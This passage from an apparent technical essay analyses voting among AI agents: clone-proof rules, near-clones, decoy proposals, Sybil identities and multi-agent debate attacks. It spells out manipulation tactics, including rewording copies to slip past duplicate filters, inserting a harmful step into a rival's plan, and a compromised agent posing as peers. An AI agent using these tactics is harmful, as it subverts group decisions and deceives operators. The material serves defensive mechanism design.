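*From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* instead considers an option deciding whether to run. Running is obviously dominant if its worst result is at least as good as the best result of withdrawing. Instant-runoff voting fails this stricter test. In the 12-agent vote, if a₁ runs and b withdraws, c wins. If a₁ withdraws and everyone else runs, a₂ wins, which is better for a₁. The comparison is misleading because b runs only in the second case, but an agent has to reason through the cases to see that.

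A composition-consistent rule can avoid this by counting the votes with the tree and waiting until the count reaches an option's branch to ask whether that option is running. a₁ and a₂ would then decide only after the a family had beaten b and c. At that point, the best result a₁ can get by withdrawing is a win for a₂, which is also the worst result it can get by running.

This resembles a vote between parties followed by a primary inside the winning party. It also helps agents that understand the rule but don't trust the operator. The operator only needs to promise each agent that, if its option runs, the winner will come from that option's smallest clone set, and the agent can check this from the result.

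### What if agents have other aims?

The model's weak point is its assumption that an option's preferences depend only on clone distance. In the 12-agent vote, b is at distance 3 from both a₂ and c, so the model treats b as indifferent between them. But all four agents that rank b first rank c second, and b's author may well prefer c to a₂ too. If b withdraws, c beats both versions of a by seven votes to five and wins under all four clone-proof rules from the previous section. Composition consistency doesn't prevent this, because b isn't a clone of any other option.

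An agent can use the same trick in reverse. If only a and c are on the ballot, c wins by seven votes to five. The agent that wrote a can then make a win by submitting b. Because b is a separate plan, not a copy, this isn't a capture as defined earlier. But b is harder to write than a decoy, because most agents have to prefer a to b, and most have to prefer b to c by a larger margin than c's lead over a.

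Clone-proof rules offer more protection against an agent whose own proposal is a clone. Suppose the agent that proposed a₁ would rather see b win than a₂, a clone of a₁. Withdrawing a₁ won't make b win, because removing a clone never changes whether an option outside the clone set wins. A clone can affect only which member of its own clone set wins.

Other agents may be unsure which version of their plan the group will prefer. They have a good reason to submit every version, since under a clone-proof rule the extra ones can't hurt the family's chance of winning. If the rule is also composition-consistent, the group benefits from the choice, but every agent has more proposals to read.

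In the general version of the candidacy game, which appears in *New Results on Equilibria in Strategic Candidacy* (2013), each candidate has its own ranking of all the candidates, and withdrawals can hurt every voter. Dutta and colleagues give an example with four candidates and three voters, who rank them c, d, a, b; d, a, b, c; and b, c, d, a. Suppose the voters compare c with a, the winner with b, and that winner with d, again looking ahead. Then c wins if d runs, and a wins if d stays out. A candidate d that prefers a to c will therefore stay out, and the voters get a, although all three prefer d to a.

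Agents that write proposals often also vote on them, which changes the theory slightly. Dutta and colleagues describe a rule for three candidates, who all vote, and one additional voter. If two candidates run, the additional voter chooses between them. If all three run, that voter only sets the order in which the candidates vote on one another. If each candidate ranks itself first, none can get a result it prefers by withdrawing. No single voter always decides the result. But if two candidates both rank the third second, the third wins even if the additional voter ranks it last.

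## What happens when the copies are only near-identical?

A clone-proof rule guarantees nothing about two versions of a proposal if even one voter ranks another plan between them. A voter may do this without being hostile, either because it cares about the one detail that differs or because it is a language model whose rankings vary a little from run to run.

Suppose each voter has a 2% chance of separating two versions of a plan, independently of the others. The chance that every voter keeps the versions together is about 90% with five voters, about 13% with 100, and almost zero with 1,000.

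### How close are two options?

Delemazure measures closeness in two ways. Write n for the number of voters and σᵢ(x) for the place of option x on voter i's ballot. The measure α is the share of voters who do not rank x and y next to each other:

α = (number of voters with |σᵢ(x) − σᵢ(y)| > 1) / n

The measure β is the average number of swaps between neighbouring options that it takes to bring x and y together:

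β = Σ (|σᵢ(x) − σᵢ(y)| − 1) / n

Suppose five agents rank four plans. Three rank them A, B, B′, C, one ranks them B, B′, A, C, and one ranks them B, A, C, B′. Only the last agent separates B from B′, so α is 1/5. On that agent's ballot, B′ has to move past C and A to reach B, which takes two swaps, so β is 2/5. For perfect clones, both measures are 0.

The two measures, α and β, can disagree about which of two votes has x and y closer to being clones. In one vote on ten options, 70% of the voters rank x and y next to each other and the rest rank them first and last. In another, 60% rank them next to each other and the rest put a single option between them. The first vote has a lower α (0.3 against 0.4) but a higher β (2.4 against 0.4). Most people would probably say that x and y are more alike in the second vote.

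Some closeness is inevitable because, with m options, the average α over all pairs is always (m − 2)/m and the average β is always (m − 2)/3. For example, if five agents rank four plans, at least one pair of plans must be side by side on three or more ballots, even if the plans have nothing in common.

### Why majority rules cannot ignore every near-clone

We might ask a rule to treat near-clones exactly as it treats clones, so that removing either one leaves the result intact whenever α is small enough. Delemazure proves that no rule can do this if it follows the majority when there are only two options. His proof uses three options and 2k + 1 voters:

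| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| k | a, b, c |
| k | c, b, a |
| 1 | a, c, b |

Options b and c are perfect clones. Only one voter separates a from b, so for that pair α is 1/(2k + 1), which is as small as we like if k is large. But every possible winner causes a contradiction:

- If b wins, its clone c should win once b is gone. Instead, a beats c by k + 1 votes to k.
- If c wins, b should win once c is gone. Instead, a beats b by k + 1 votes to k.
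- If a wins, its near-clone b should win once a is gone. Instead, c beats b by k + 1 votes to k.

This failure is less alarming than it sounds, because nobody has gained from a copy. More than half of the voters rank a first, so a should win. The requirement fails because b would have to win in a's place, although one voter ranks a first and b last.

Delemazure therefore also considers a weaker requirement. It must be possible to remove at least one of the two near-clones without changing whether the pair wins or whether any outside option wins. With four or more options, instant-runoff voting, ranked pairs and the Schulze method all fail even this, however small α is. Here is his example for instant-runoff voting, with 101 voters:

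| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 24 | a, b, c, d |
| 24 | b, a, c, d |
| 24 | d, a, b, c |
| 25 | c, d, a, b |
| 2 | a, d, b, c |
| 2 | b, d, a, c |

Only four of the 101 voters rank c or d between a and b, so α is about 4%. With both a and b on the ballot, they have 26 first choices each, c has 25 and d has 24. The count eliminates d, then c, and a beats b by 75 votes to 26.

Without b, a starts with 50 votes, d with 26 and c with 25. The count eliminates c, whose votes all go to d, and d wins by 51 to 50. Removing a instead of b also lets d win by 51 to 50. So neither version would have won alone, but an agent that submits both wins with one of them.

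The result changes because of the two voters who rank b, d, a, c. When b is absent, they support d, which lifts d above c. If they had ranked a directly after b, a would have won with or without b on the ballot.

The capture also needs two very close results, since c and d are one vote apart in the first round and a would lose to d by one vote. Ranked pairs and the Schulze method elect a in this vote with or without b. Delemazure gives a different example for those two rules, in which 13 voters out of an arbitrarily large group separate a from b. In that example, c wins if b is missing, d wins if a is missing, and a wins if both are on the ballot.

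### When does some protection survive?

With only three options, the weaker requirement is much easier to meet. Delemazure shows that instant-runoff voting meets it when α is at most 1/3, and that ranked pairs and the Schulze method meet it for any α, provided in each case that the rule produces a single winner.

Under instant-runoff voting, if one of the near-clones a and b is eliminated first, removing it beforehand changes nothing. If c is eliminated first, at most a third of the voters rank c first. At most another third rank it between a and b, so at least a third rank it last. At least half of the voters who put c in the middle must rank the same version first, either a or b. Together with the voters who rank c last, they make up at least half of all voters, and they all prefer that version to c, so c could not have beaten both versions.

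Meeting the weaker requirement doesn't rule out spoilers. In the simplified Burlington election, only the 29 voters who ranked Democrat, Progressive, Republican put another candidate between the Democrat and the Republican, so α for those two is 0.29. Removing the Democrat leaves the Progressive as the winner, which satisfies the requirement, but removing the Republican makes the Democrat win.

Protection is stronger when a Condorcet winner exists. At least one of any two near-clones is then a loser, and removing that loser doesn't change the result under a rule that always elects the Condorcet winner. Delemazure cites evidence that most large real elections have a Condorcet winner.

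We can also work out how good a copy would have to be to unseat one. Suppose w beats b by a margin M(w, b), and an agent adds a near-clone b′. A ballot affects the two contests differently only if it ranks w between b and b′. At most αn ballots do that, and each changes the margin by 2, so:

M(w, b′) ≥ M(w, b) − 2αn

If w was the Condorcet winner and beat b by more than 2αn, it is still the Condorcet winner after the agent adds b′, so ranked pairs, the Schulze method and Split Cycle all elect it. Suppose w beats b by 60 votes to 40. For b′ to beat w, at least 11 of the 100 voters would have to rank b′ above w and w above b, which would make b′ a real improvement on b.

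The Borda count has no such safety margin, because an imperfect copy can still help the original. In the database vote, adding B′ gained B two points on A. If one of B's supporters had ranked B, A, B′ instead, the gain would have been one point, and A and B would have tied. A second copy, ranked next to B′ on every ballot, would then have given B the win by 12 points to 11.

### What do real votes show?

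The best data on AI-written options come from the Habermas Machine, a system of language models that Tessler, Bakker and colleagues presented in 2024. It is meant to help people with different views find common ground. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* explains that participants write down their opinions, the system drafts statements for the whole group, and the participants rank them. They can then criticise the winning statement, and the system drafts new ones.

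*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of vote in the system. In the first, the system samples 16 statements, predicts how each participant would rank them, and keeps only the winner under the Schulze method. In the second, the participants themselves rank four of these winners, and the Schulze method again picks the winner.

Delemazure analysed 2,581 votes by participants, each with five voters and four statements. He found perfect clones in 36.5% of them, compared with 17.3% of randomly generated votes of the same size. In many of the participants' votes, the voters largely agreed on the whole ranking. If every voter submits the same ranking, each statement forms a clone pair with the one below it, regardless of their content. The 36.5% figure therefore doesn't show how many votes contained near-identical texts.

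He also looked at 1,070 local elections in Scotland, where parties often run several candidates for the same council. He used only ballots that ranked every candidate, which left between 43 and 2,905 ballots per election. None of these elections contained perfect clones, but near-clones were common. In 99.4% of the pairs with an α of 0.2 or less, both candidates came from the same party.

For each pair, Delemazure checked whether removing either member would leave the result unchanged. Under this strict test, if the removed member had been the winner, the other had to win instead. The table counts a pair as near-clones if α is above 0 but no more than 0.2, which with five voters means that exactly one voter separated them.

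| Votes and pairs | Borda | Plurality | Instant-runoff | Ranked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine, perfect clones | 91% | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| Habermas Machine, near-clones | 71% | 73% | 85% | 83% |
| Habermas Machine, all pairs | 54% | 48% | 62% | 62% |
| Scotland, near-clones | 84% | 84% | 94% | 94% |
| Scotland, all pairs | 72% | 66% | 76% | 78% |

These are the shares in which the rules meet the requirement, although Delemazure's caption labels them as the shares in which the rules break it. If the caption were right, the two clone-proof rules would fail for every pair of perfect clones.

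A single dissenting voter lowers the clone-proof rules' success rate by 15 to 17 percentage points in the Habermas Machine votes, though they still do better than the Borda count. Many of the failures may be harmless cases in which a popular statement's near-clone couldn't replace it. Under the weaker requirement, both clone-proof rules succeed for 96% of near-clones and the Borda count for 93%. In Scotland, both clone-proof rules always meet this requirement for near-clones, while the Borda count meets it 92% of the time and plurality 87%.

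The rules differ more when we consider all losing options, similar or not. Removing some losing statement would have changed the result in 22% of the Habermas Machine votes under the Borda count, compared with 10% under instant-runoff voting and 5% under ranked pairs.

The choice of rule matters less when there is a clear favourite. Delemazure also studied 48 figure skating competitions, in which seven to nine judges ranked 14 to 30 skaters. Nearly half contained perfect clones, but removing a clone or near-clone never affected the result under any of the four rules.

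Nobody in these data cloned options on purpose. The Habermas Machine isn't designed to make a particular statement win, and Scottish parties run several candidates because each election fills several seats. The percentages therefore show how often similar options matter by accident. An agent that wants to win can choose which plan to copy and give the copy a flaw that everyone will notice, and it needs to do this only when the vote is close enough for the copy to matter, so we can't treat the Borda count's 91% as its chance of withstanding an attack.

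### Is the number of similar proposals ever useful information?

Chooi and colleagues call independence of clones brittle because it covers only exact clones. They also question whether a rule should ignore copies at all. Suppose a language model produces 99 neutral statements, which voters consider interchangeable, and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult, the Schulze method elects it. Chooi and colleagues would rather the rule take into account that the insult was a rare output.

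Their alternative gives groups of voters a veto in proportion to their size. For example, 30% of the voters can block a statement if they all prefer more than 70% of the possible statements to it. This seems reasonable when the operator controls the model that generates the statements, as with the Habermas Machine.

If competing agents write the options and each submission counts equally, submitting copies of an option can give its supporters more veto power. In the original database vote, A's supporters are 60% of the voters, so they can block B if they prefer more than 40% of the options to it. A is half of the options, so they block B and only A remains. After the agent adds B′, A is only a third of the options, and its supporters can no longer block B. B's two supporters now prefer two-thirds of the options to A, which is above the 60% threshold they must exceed to block it. All five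 agents prefer B to B′, so together they can block B′, leaving only B.

### Near-duplicate answers in AI training

Developers face a similar problem when they train language models on human preferences. Annotators say which of two answers they prefer. The developers then fit a reward function, which gives each answer a score, and train the model to write answers that score highly. The standard method fits the scores with the same Bradley–Terry formula that Arena uses, plus a penalty of strength λ that keeps the scores from growing too large.

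Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the fitted score r(x) of every answer x satisfies:

W(x) = λ·r(x) + Ŵ(x)

Here W(x) is the average share of comparisons that x wins against the answers in the data, and Ŵ(x) is the share that the fitted scores predict. Answers with higher win rates always get higher scores, so the method ranks answers by their average win rate, much as the Borda count does. Siththaranjan and colleagues had already noticed this in 2023.

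Procaccia and colleagues give an example with three answers and three groups of annotators. Each answer's score is the sum of its win rates, counting a comparison with itself as half a win. The scores are 1.59 for a, 1.50 for b and 1.41 for c. Adding an exact copy of c puts b ahead of a by 2.14 to 2.04, because b beats c 64% of the time and a beats it only 45% of the time. Copying a third proposal here changes which answer the reward function rates highest.

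A method is robust to approximate clones if adding an answer close enough to an existing one changes the scores as little as we like. One way to achieve this is to treat each answer as a point in space, using an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text's meaning. An answer's weight is the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Each comparison between two answers then counts in proportion to the product of their weights.

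For example, suppose the space is a square with sides of length 1 and the data contain answers at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If somebody adds a near-copy of the third answer at (0.9, 1), the copy gets a weight of about 0.395 and the original keeps 0.025. Together they have 0.42, slightly more than the 0.375 the original had alone, so the other two answers lose little.

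Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted method is robust, assuming each annotator's opinion of an answer changes gradually as the text changes. They also tested it on descriptions of Paris, using GPT-4o-mini both to write the descriptions and to simulate annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-copies changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art under the standard method, but the rewards barely changed under the weighted method. They say this one artificial example does not show how common the problem is in practice.

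### Would the same weights protect a vote among agents?

Weighting would not stop a decoy. Suppose an operator gives A half of the weight in the database vote and gives B and B′ a quarter each. The weighted win rates, again counting half a win for an option against itself, are:

A: ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.55

B: ½ × 0.4 + ¼ × 0.5 + ¼ × 1 = 0.575

B still wins, because every agent ranks it above B′. The proof by Procaccia and colleagues doesn't apply here, since their annotators choose between two nearly identical answers almost at random. If the operator counted the contest between B and B′ as a draw, B's rate would fall to 0.45, its value without the decoy.

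Two almost identical items can also get very different weights, a fault that Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026) point out in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*. In the square, the near-copy took almost all of the original's weight. This does little harm to the reward function, because beating the copy is worth about as much as beating the original. The fault would matter more if the weight decided how much an item itself counted. For benchmarks that combine many tasks into one score, Berriaud and Wattenhofer warn that carefully placed near-copies could take all the weight from the originals.

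They construct weights that avoid these jumps and leave distant items almost unaffected by a new copy. But they show that weights that treat symmetrical items alike can't always both give near-copies almost equal weights and keep a group's total weight close to what a single item would have had.

### Can an operator find and merge near-copies?

An operator could instead compare the texts before the vote and merge any closer than some threshold. Procaccia and colleagues say that merging exact duplicates would make the standard reward-fitting method ignore exact clones, but that no such preprocessing can make it robust to near-copies. Wherever the operator sets the threshold, two texts just outside it still count separately. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping answers by common features, but note that the groups could also be near-copies of one another.

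The operator could also look for near-clones in the ballots. *Discovering Consistent Subelections* (2024) gives a fast method for finding options that many voters rank together. Any such set appears as an unbroken block on at least one ballot, so a program can list the blocks of a given size and count how often each occurs. With five agents and 20 proposals, there are only 95 blocks of two to check.

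Dividing all the proposals into groups of near-clones is harder. Faliszewski, Janeczko and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Imperfect Clones in Elections*, show that this is easy if groups have at most two members and a pair qualifies whenever enough voters rank the two together. If groups can have three members, the problem is NP-complete even with 14 voters. They also study groups whose members every voter ranks with at most q proposals from outside the group in between. Finding a division into these groups is NP-complete in general but manageable when q is small. For practical use, they recommend heuristics such as integer programming solvers.

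Approval voting doesn't make near-clones easier to detect. Delemazure, Faliszewski and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Approximate Clones under Approval Voting*, measure the difference between two options by the number of voters who approve one but not the other. Dividing options into groups of perfect clones is easy, but the problem becomes NP-complete in general once the operator allows a difference of even one voter. Two unpopular options can also look like near-clones even if no voter approves both, because almost everyone rejects them.

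These results are unlikely to matter to an operator with 20 proposals, since a program can quickly check all 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. A bigger problem is that the operator gets the evidence only after the agents have voted. An agent that wrote two versions of a proposal can rank them apart on its own ballot, a tactic that could also defeat the tree-based repair of the Borda count. Unrelated proposals can also be ranked close together by chance, especially when few agents vote.

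Checking the texts avoids both problems, but an agent can reword its copy until the embedding moves past the threshold. It might change the order of the steps, replace the examples or describe the plan for a different audience. If the operator announces which submissions it has rejected as duplicates, the agent can keep trying until one gets through. Voters who read for content may still rank the two versions together, which is enough for the decoy to work. A language model that judges whether two plans lead to the same actions would be harder to fool with new wording, but it would still have to decide whether a pointless extra week makes B′ a different plan.

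Merging also gives agents a new way to attack. An agent could submit a rival's plan with one harmful step added, for example deleting the backups before anyone has checked the new database. The two texts would be nearly identical, and an operator who kept only one might keep the harmful version. It would be safer to keep both texts, treat them as one option in the main vote, and let the agents choose between them if that option wins.

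A text filter matters more to an operator using the Borda count than to one using a clone-proof rule, which would elect A in the database vote even if the filter missed B′.

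## What happens when an agent copies itself as a voter?

Clone-proof rules protect the database vote against decoys of B, but not against two extra voters. With only two options, no rule that follows the majority can protect against extra voters. If h agents prefer A and a smaller number s prefer B, h − s + 1 extra votes for B put it in the lead. To keep electing A, the rule would have to go against most of the ballots, and nothing on a ballot shows which principal controls it. Even simple majority therefore gives voters a reason to vote twice, as Wagman and Conitzer (2008) point out in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*.

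With three or more options, an agent that copies itself as a voter may need fewer copies to change the winner under a clone-proof rule than under the Borda count. Take the 12-agent vote with one version of a, in which five agents rank a, b, c, four rank b, c, a, and three rank c, a, b. Suppose one of the last three adds copies of its own ballot. Under instant-runoff voting, two copies make c win, because b is now eliminated first and its four ballots go to c. The agent needs three copies to make c win under ranked pairs, the Schulze method or Split Cycle, and four under the Borda count.

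The comparison reverses if the agent can also copy proposals. With one decoy of c on the ballot, a single extra voter makes c win the Borda count with 25 points, against 22 for b and 19 for a. The decoy has no effect under the four clone-proof rules.

### How do decoys and extra voters combine?

Suppose 99 honest agents rank a over b. The agent that wrote b controls p votes, including its own, and adds Q decoys. Assume that the honest agents rank all the decoys just below b, and that the attacker's ballots put b first and a last. As in the earlier votes between two plans, each side's strength is its number of voters times its number of versions, so b wins the Borda count when:

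p·(Q + 1) > 99

The next table counts the extra identities and decoys the attacker needs, given that it was entitled to one vote.

| Votes the attacker controls | Decoys needed | Extra identities plus decoys |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 99 |
| 2 | 49 | 50 |
| 5 | 19 | 23 |
| 10 | 9 | 18 |
| 20 | 4 | 23 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 |
| 100 | 0 | 99 |

Under ranked pairs, the decoys don't help the attacker. Option a beats b and every decoy by 99 votes to p, so the attacker needs 100 votes to win outright.

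Under the Borda count, combining extra votes with decoy proposals takes far fewer copies than using either alone, and the difference grows with the size of the group. Against 9,999 honest agents, the attacker needs 100 votes and 99 decoys, compared with 10,000 votes under ranked pairs. The smallest number of copies needed under Borda grows with the square root of the number of honest opponents, so a large electorate gives less protection than we might expect.

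The best mix of extra identities and decoys depends on their prices. If an extra identity costs 25 times as much as a decoy, the cheapest way to beat 99 honest agents is with one extra identity and 49 decoys. Any honest supporters of b also count towards p, because their ballots have the same effect as the attacker's.

The formula also depends on how the honest agents rank the decoys. Suppose k of the 99 notice the attack and rank b below every decoy. Each of them takes Q points away from b, and the condition becomes p·(Q + 1) > 99 + k·Q. If the attacker has ten votes and one honest agent does this, the attacker needs ten decoys instead of nine. If ten honest agents do it, b can't win with any number of decoys.

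However, a decoy might win instead. If every agent ranks the same decoy above the others, that decoy overtakes *a* once there are 19 decoys. The attacker may be content with this, since the decoy is only a slightly worse version of its plan.

Some systems are vulnerable to both methods at once because each participant submits an answer and also ranks the other answers. *Fortytwo* (2025) describes a system in which AI agents choose the best answer by ranking one another's. It lists colluding identities as a threat, since they could submit low-effort answers, rank each other's highly and rank everyone else's poorly.

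### Can a voting rule make extra votes worthless?

A voting rule is false-name-proof if no voter gains by casting extra votes under other identities. Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, distinguish two forms:

- Under the weak form, a voter never gains by adding copies of its own ballot.
- Under the strong form, a voter never gains by adding any ballots at all, including ones that differ from its own.

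Most earlier work uses the strong form and calls it simply false-name-proofness. Bonifacio and Fioravanti study the weak form because it covers the simplest kind of cheating, such as reloading a web page and clicking the same option again.

The difference matters in the 12-agent vote under the Borda count. Adding three more copies of the ballot c, a, b only ties c with a at 16 points. If one of the three is c, b, a instead, c wins with 16 points to 15 for a and 14 for b. An AI agent can vary its ballots as easily as it can repeat them, so the strong form is more relevant here.

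Most of the results below also require participation, meaning that no voter does better by abstaining. Many of them require neutrality too, meaning that the rule treats all options alike.

Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, worked out exactly which neutral rules satisfy participation and the strong form, if the rule treats all voters alike and may use chance. They all work as follows:

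1. With some fixed probability, which can be zero, the rule picks an option at random and ignores the ballots.
2. Otherwise, it draws two options at random. If every voter prefers the same one, that option wins. If the voters disagree, a fair coin decides.

If 99 agents prefer a and one prefers b, each option has a 50% chance of winning. When there are many proposals, even one that every agent ranks first is unlikely to win, because it can win only if the rule draws it at random. With 20 proposals, its chance is 10%, even if the rule never ignores the ballots.

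These rules fully protect the vote against extra voters, but they aren't clone-proof, so extra proposals can still change the outcome. Suppose the single supporter of proposal b adds Q decoys, and every agent ranks them just below b. The rule draws proposal a with probability 2/(Q + 2), and a then wins half the time, so its chance of winning is 1/(Q + 2). Nine decoys reduce that chance from 1/2 to 1/11. Proposal a has the same chance when the rule ignores the ballots, so it makes no difference how often the rule does this.

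No rule without a random element meets the strong form if voters may have any preferences and at least three options can win. Bonifacio and Fioravanti cite a proof by Bu (2013) that any rule meeting the strong form is immune to dishonest voting and treats all voters alike. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved that no rule can have both properties under these conditions.

### Does the weaker form help?

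Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that even the weak form, combined with participation, rules out neutrality when the rule must always name one winner. Their argument is short:

1. Suppose one agent votes, and a second ballot with the same ranking then arrives. By the weak form, the first agent doesn't prefer the result with the second ballot. By participation, whoever cast the second ballot doesn't prefer the result without it. The two have the same ranking, with no ties in it, so the results must be identical.
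2. It follows that replacing an agent with another that has the same ranking changes nothing. We can add the newcomer first and then remove the original, and neither step affects the result. The rule therefore treats all voters alike.
3. A rule that treats all voters alike can't also treat all options alike. Suppose three agents rank a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b, and the rule elects a. Now rename a as b, b as c, and c as a. The same three rankings are still there, held by different agents, so a should win again. But neutrality requires the winner to change its name with the options, so b should win.

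The loss of neutrality is tolerable by itself, because any rule that always produces a single winner has to break ties somehow. The first step is more damaging, because it means the result can depend only on which rankings appear on the ballots, not on how many agents submitted each one. With two options, for example, a vote of 99 to 1 must give the same result as a vote of 1 to 99.

One such rule counts each different ranking once, applies the Borda count and breaks ties in a fixed order. In the 12-agent vote, the three different rankings give a, b and c three points each, and further copies of any of them change nothing. But a single extra ballot ranking the options c, b, a makes c win with five points. Since three options have only six possible rankings, a large group will probably submit all six. If it does, the options tie and the tie-break always produces the same winner.

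### What if voters' preferences are restricted?

These results assume that voters may rank the options in any order. The outlook is better if a group is choosing a set of items, such as which of several software fixes to install, and preferences are separable, meaning that an agent considers each fix good or bad and adding a good one improves the set, whatever else is in it.

Bonifacio and Fioravanti cite an earlier result that only two neutral rules are also immune to dishonest voting and allow any set to win. Under the first, the group adopts an item if at least one agent votes for it. Under the second, it adopts an item only if every agent does. An agent gains nothing from extra votes under either rule, because one vote is already enough to adopt any item under the first and to block any item under the second.

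Bonifacio and Fioravanti describe a less extreme rule that satisfies the weak form. It takes each agent's favourite set of items, counts each different set once, and adopts any item that appears in more than half of them. Suppose 60 agents want fixes x and y, 39 want only x, and one wants only z. Two of the three different sets include x, so the group adopts x. If the last agent adds two ballots, one for x and z and one for y and z, then z is in three of five sets and the group adopts it too.

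They also prove that if the group allows even one kind of preference that isn't separable, at least one rule that used to satisfy participation will violate it. Preferences over competing proposals usually aren't separable. In the database vote, for example, the agents want plan A or plan B, and none of them would want to carry out both.

Some rules are also false-name-proof for choices along a scale, such as how many weeks the move should take, if each agent prefers lengths closer to its ideal. Taking the median is not false-name-proof, because an agent that wants a long move can raise the median by casting extra votes.

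### What if every extra vote has a cost?

Conitzer's result assumes that extra votes are free. Wagman and Conitzer suppose instead that each agent has one free vote and pays c for each extra one. Their model has two options, and an agent values a win for its favourite at 1 and a loss at 0. A rule is false-name-proof if an extra vote never gains an agent more than it costs.

Their best rule, FNP2, elects a unanimous choice with certainty. If both options have votes and A has at least as many as B, the probability that A wins is:

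P(A) = min{1, ½ + c·(votes for A − votes for B)}

When votes are evenly split, a neutral rule must give each option a 50% chance. Each extra vote can raise an option's chance by at most c, because otherwise somebody would buy that vote. FNP2 always raises the chance by the maximum allowed, so no other rule that meets the conditions follows the majority more closely.

With c = 0.15, A wins the database vote with probability 0.65. Two extra votes for B would raise B's chance from 0.35 to 0.65, but they would cost 0.30, so the agent gains nothing.

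FNP2 uses chance only when the margin is below 1/(2c), and such close results become less likely as the group grows. Wagman and Conitzer prove that, if agents' preferences are independent, the probability of electing the majority's choice approaches 1. If each agent is equally likely to prefer either option and c is 0.1, FNP2 goes against the majority 31% of the time with five agents and about 3% of the time with 1,001.

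The difficulty for AI agents is that c is the cost of an identity divided by the value of winning. If an identity costs ten cents and a win is worth $1,000, then c is 0.0001, and an option with 99 votes out of 100 wins only 51% of the time. *Deliberative Curation* puts the marginal cost of a new agent identity near zero, which would reduce the vote to Conitzer's coin toss.

If an operator assumes a cost higher than the real one, the rule is no longer safe. Suppose the operator uses FNP2 with c = 0.15 in the database vote, but the real cost is 0.01. The agent behind B can then guarantee a win with five extra votes, at a total cost of 0.05.

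FNP2 also fails if agents share the cost of extra votes. If two agents prefer A and two prefer B, A's supporters can agree to cast one extra vote each, which raises A's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.8. Each supporter gains 0.3 at a cost of 0.15. Wagman and Conitzer derive the best rule that prevents such deals, but it follows the majority much less closely. With 600 votes to 400 and c = 0.1, the larger side wins only 54% of the time, whereas it would always win under FNP2.

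*Essays on Privacy, Information, and Anonymous Transactions* (Wagman, 2009) gives the full proofs and a similar rule for three options. The three-option rule also assumes that agents care only whether their favourite wins and that every option receives at least one vote. When c is at least 2/3, this rule is the same as plurality. Extra votes are then too expensive to be worth buying, but similar proposals still split their support, so paying for votes doesn't remove the problem of clones.

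For four or more options, Wagman proposes having a computer search for a suitable rule. Conitzer and Yokoo (2010), in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*, conclude that the most promising approaches combine such rules with other techniques.

### How do extra agents affect a debate?

The experiments on extra AI agents used debates, not ranked votes. In a debate, several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and may then change their own. A false agent can therefore change what the honest agents believe, or at least what they say, whereas in a ranked vote it adds one ballot and leaves the others unchanged.

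*MAD-SPEAR* (Cui and Du, 2025) tested groups of four agents in which one compromised agent also posed as two others. On one set of maths problems, the group's accuracy fell from 100% to 26.67%. On questions about logical fallacies, it fell from 86.67% to 46.67%, and in a group whose members all ran on the same model, it fell from 94% to 78%.

These figures don't isolate the effect of the number of agents, because the compromised agent also used other means of persuasion. The first four percentages are all multiples of one-fifteenth, so each test probably had only about 15 questions. The models tested, such as DeepSeek-R1, are also well behind the current best.

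Reid and colleagues cite this experiment in the August 2026 framework as an example of a Sybil attack in which an agent compromises others. In their main example of fabricated identities, an agent builds a reputation by registering several identities that report good dealings with one another, so a stranger checking its record sees a trader with many satisfied partners. They also cite evidence that one persuasive adversary can lower a debating group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points without any extra identities.

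The effect of numbers is easier to see when researchers show a model made-up answers attributed to other participants. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open-weight models questions along with the same wrong answer from seven peers. On average, the models switched from their own answer to the peers' answer in 13.3% of cases, or 6.7% when they reasoned step by step first. Cui and Du found a much larger effect, although with different tasks and models.

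The rate also depended on how the peers were labeled. It rose to 16.7% when Soffer and colleagues told a model that the peers belonged to its own group, and fell to 7.6% when they said the peers belonged to another group. This matters because someone who invents identities can usually choose how to describe them. One peer with the right answer helped little if it came from the same group as the others, whereas in the classic human experiments a single ally cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%.

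Adding more participants who agree with each other doesn't always put more pressure on a model to conform. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) asked six recent models to choose a word to complete a sentence, 100 times for each question. They then repeated the questions with answers from 1, 2, 5 or 10 invented participants, who all chose the word that the model had chosen less often.

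If the model often used both words on its own, one participant raised the share of the less common word by 22 percentage points and ten raised it by 49, with almost all of the increase coming from the first five. For words with a very different meaning, the effect was close to zero. Each false ballot counts equally in a majority vote, but in a debate a few false agents may achieve nearly as much as many, mainly in favour of an answer that the honest agents were already fairly likely to give.

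Duplicate reports from agents can also mislead the program that combines them. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* used more than 20,000 calls to a language model to compare many reports on one piece of evidence with reports on separate pieces. As the number of reports on the same evidence rose from 1 to 32, a method that treated them as independent became far too confident. The truth fell within its stated range in 94% of cases with one report, but only 26% with 32. The problem disappeared when 16 reports came from 16 separate sources.

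The errors in repeated reports on the same evidence had a correlation of about 0.72. By the usual formula for equally correlated errors, m reports are equivalent to m/(1 + 0.72(m − 1)) independent ones. Ten reports are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones, and no number of reports is equivalent to more than 1.4.

Agents that give in to a majority may not have been persuaded. Ni (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, examined the internal activity of four small models that had switched to their peers' answer. Some still represented the intermediate fact behind their original answer, so a stated consensus can exaggerate how far the agents agree. One model, Qwen3.5-4B, gave in on 8% of questions when it could see its earlier answer and on 89% when it couldn't. An operator could therefore collect each agent's ranking before the debate and compare it with the final ballot. This would show how many agents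 changed their rankings after hearing the others, but not which ballots came from the same principal.

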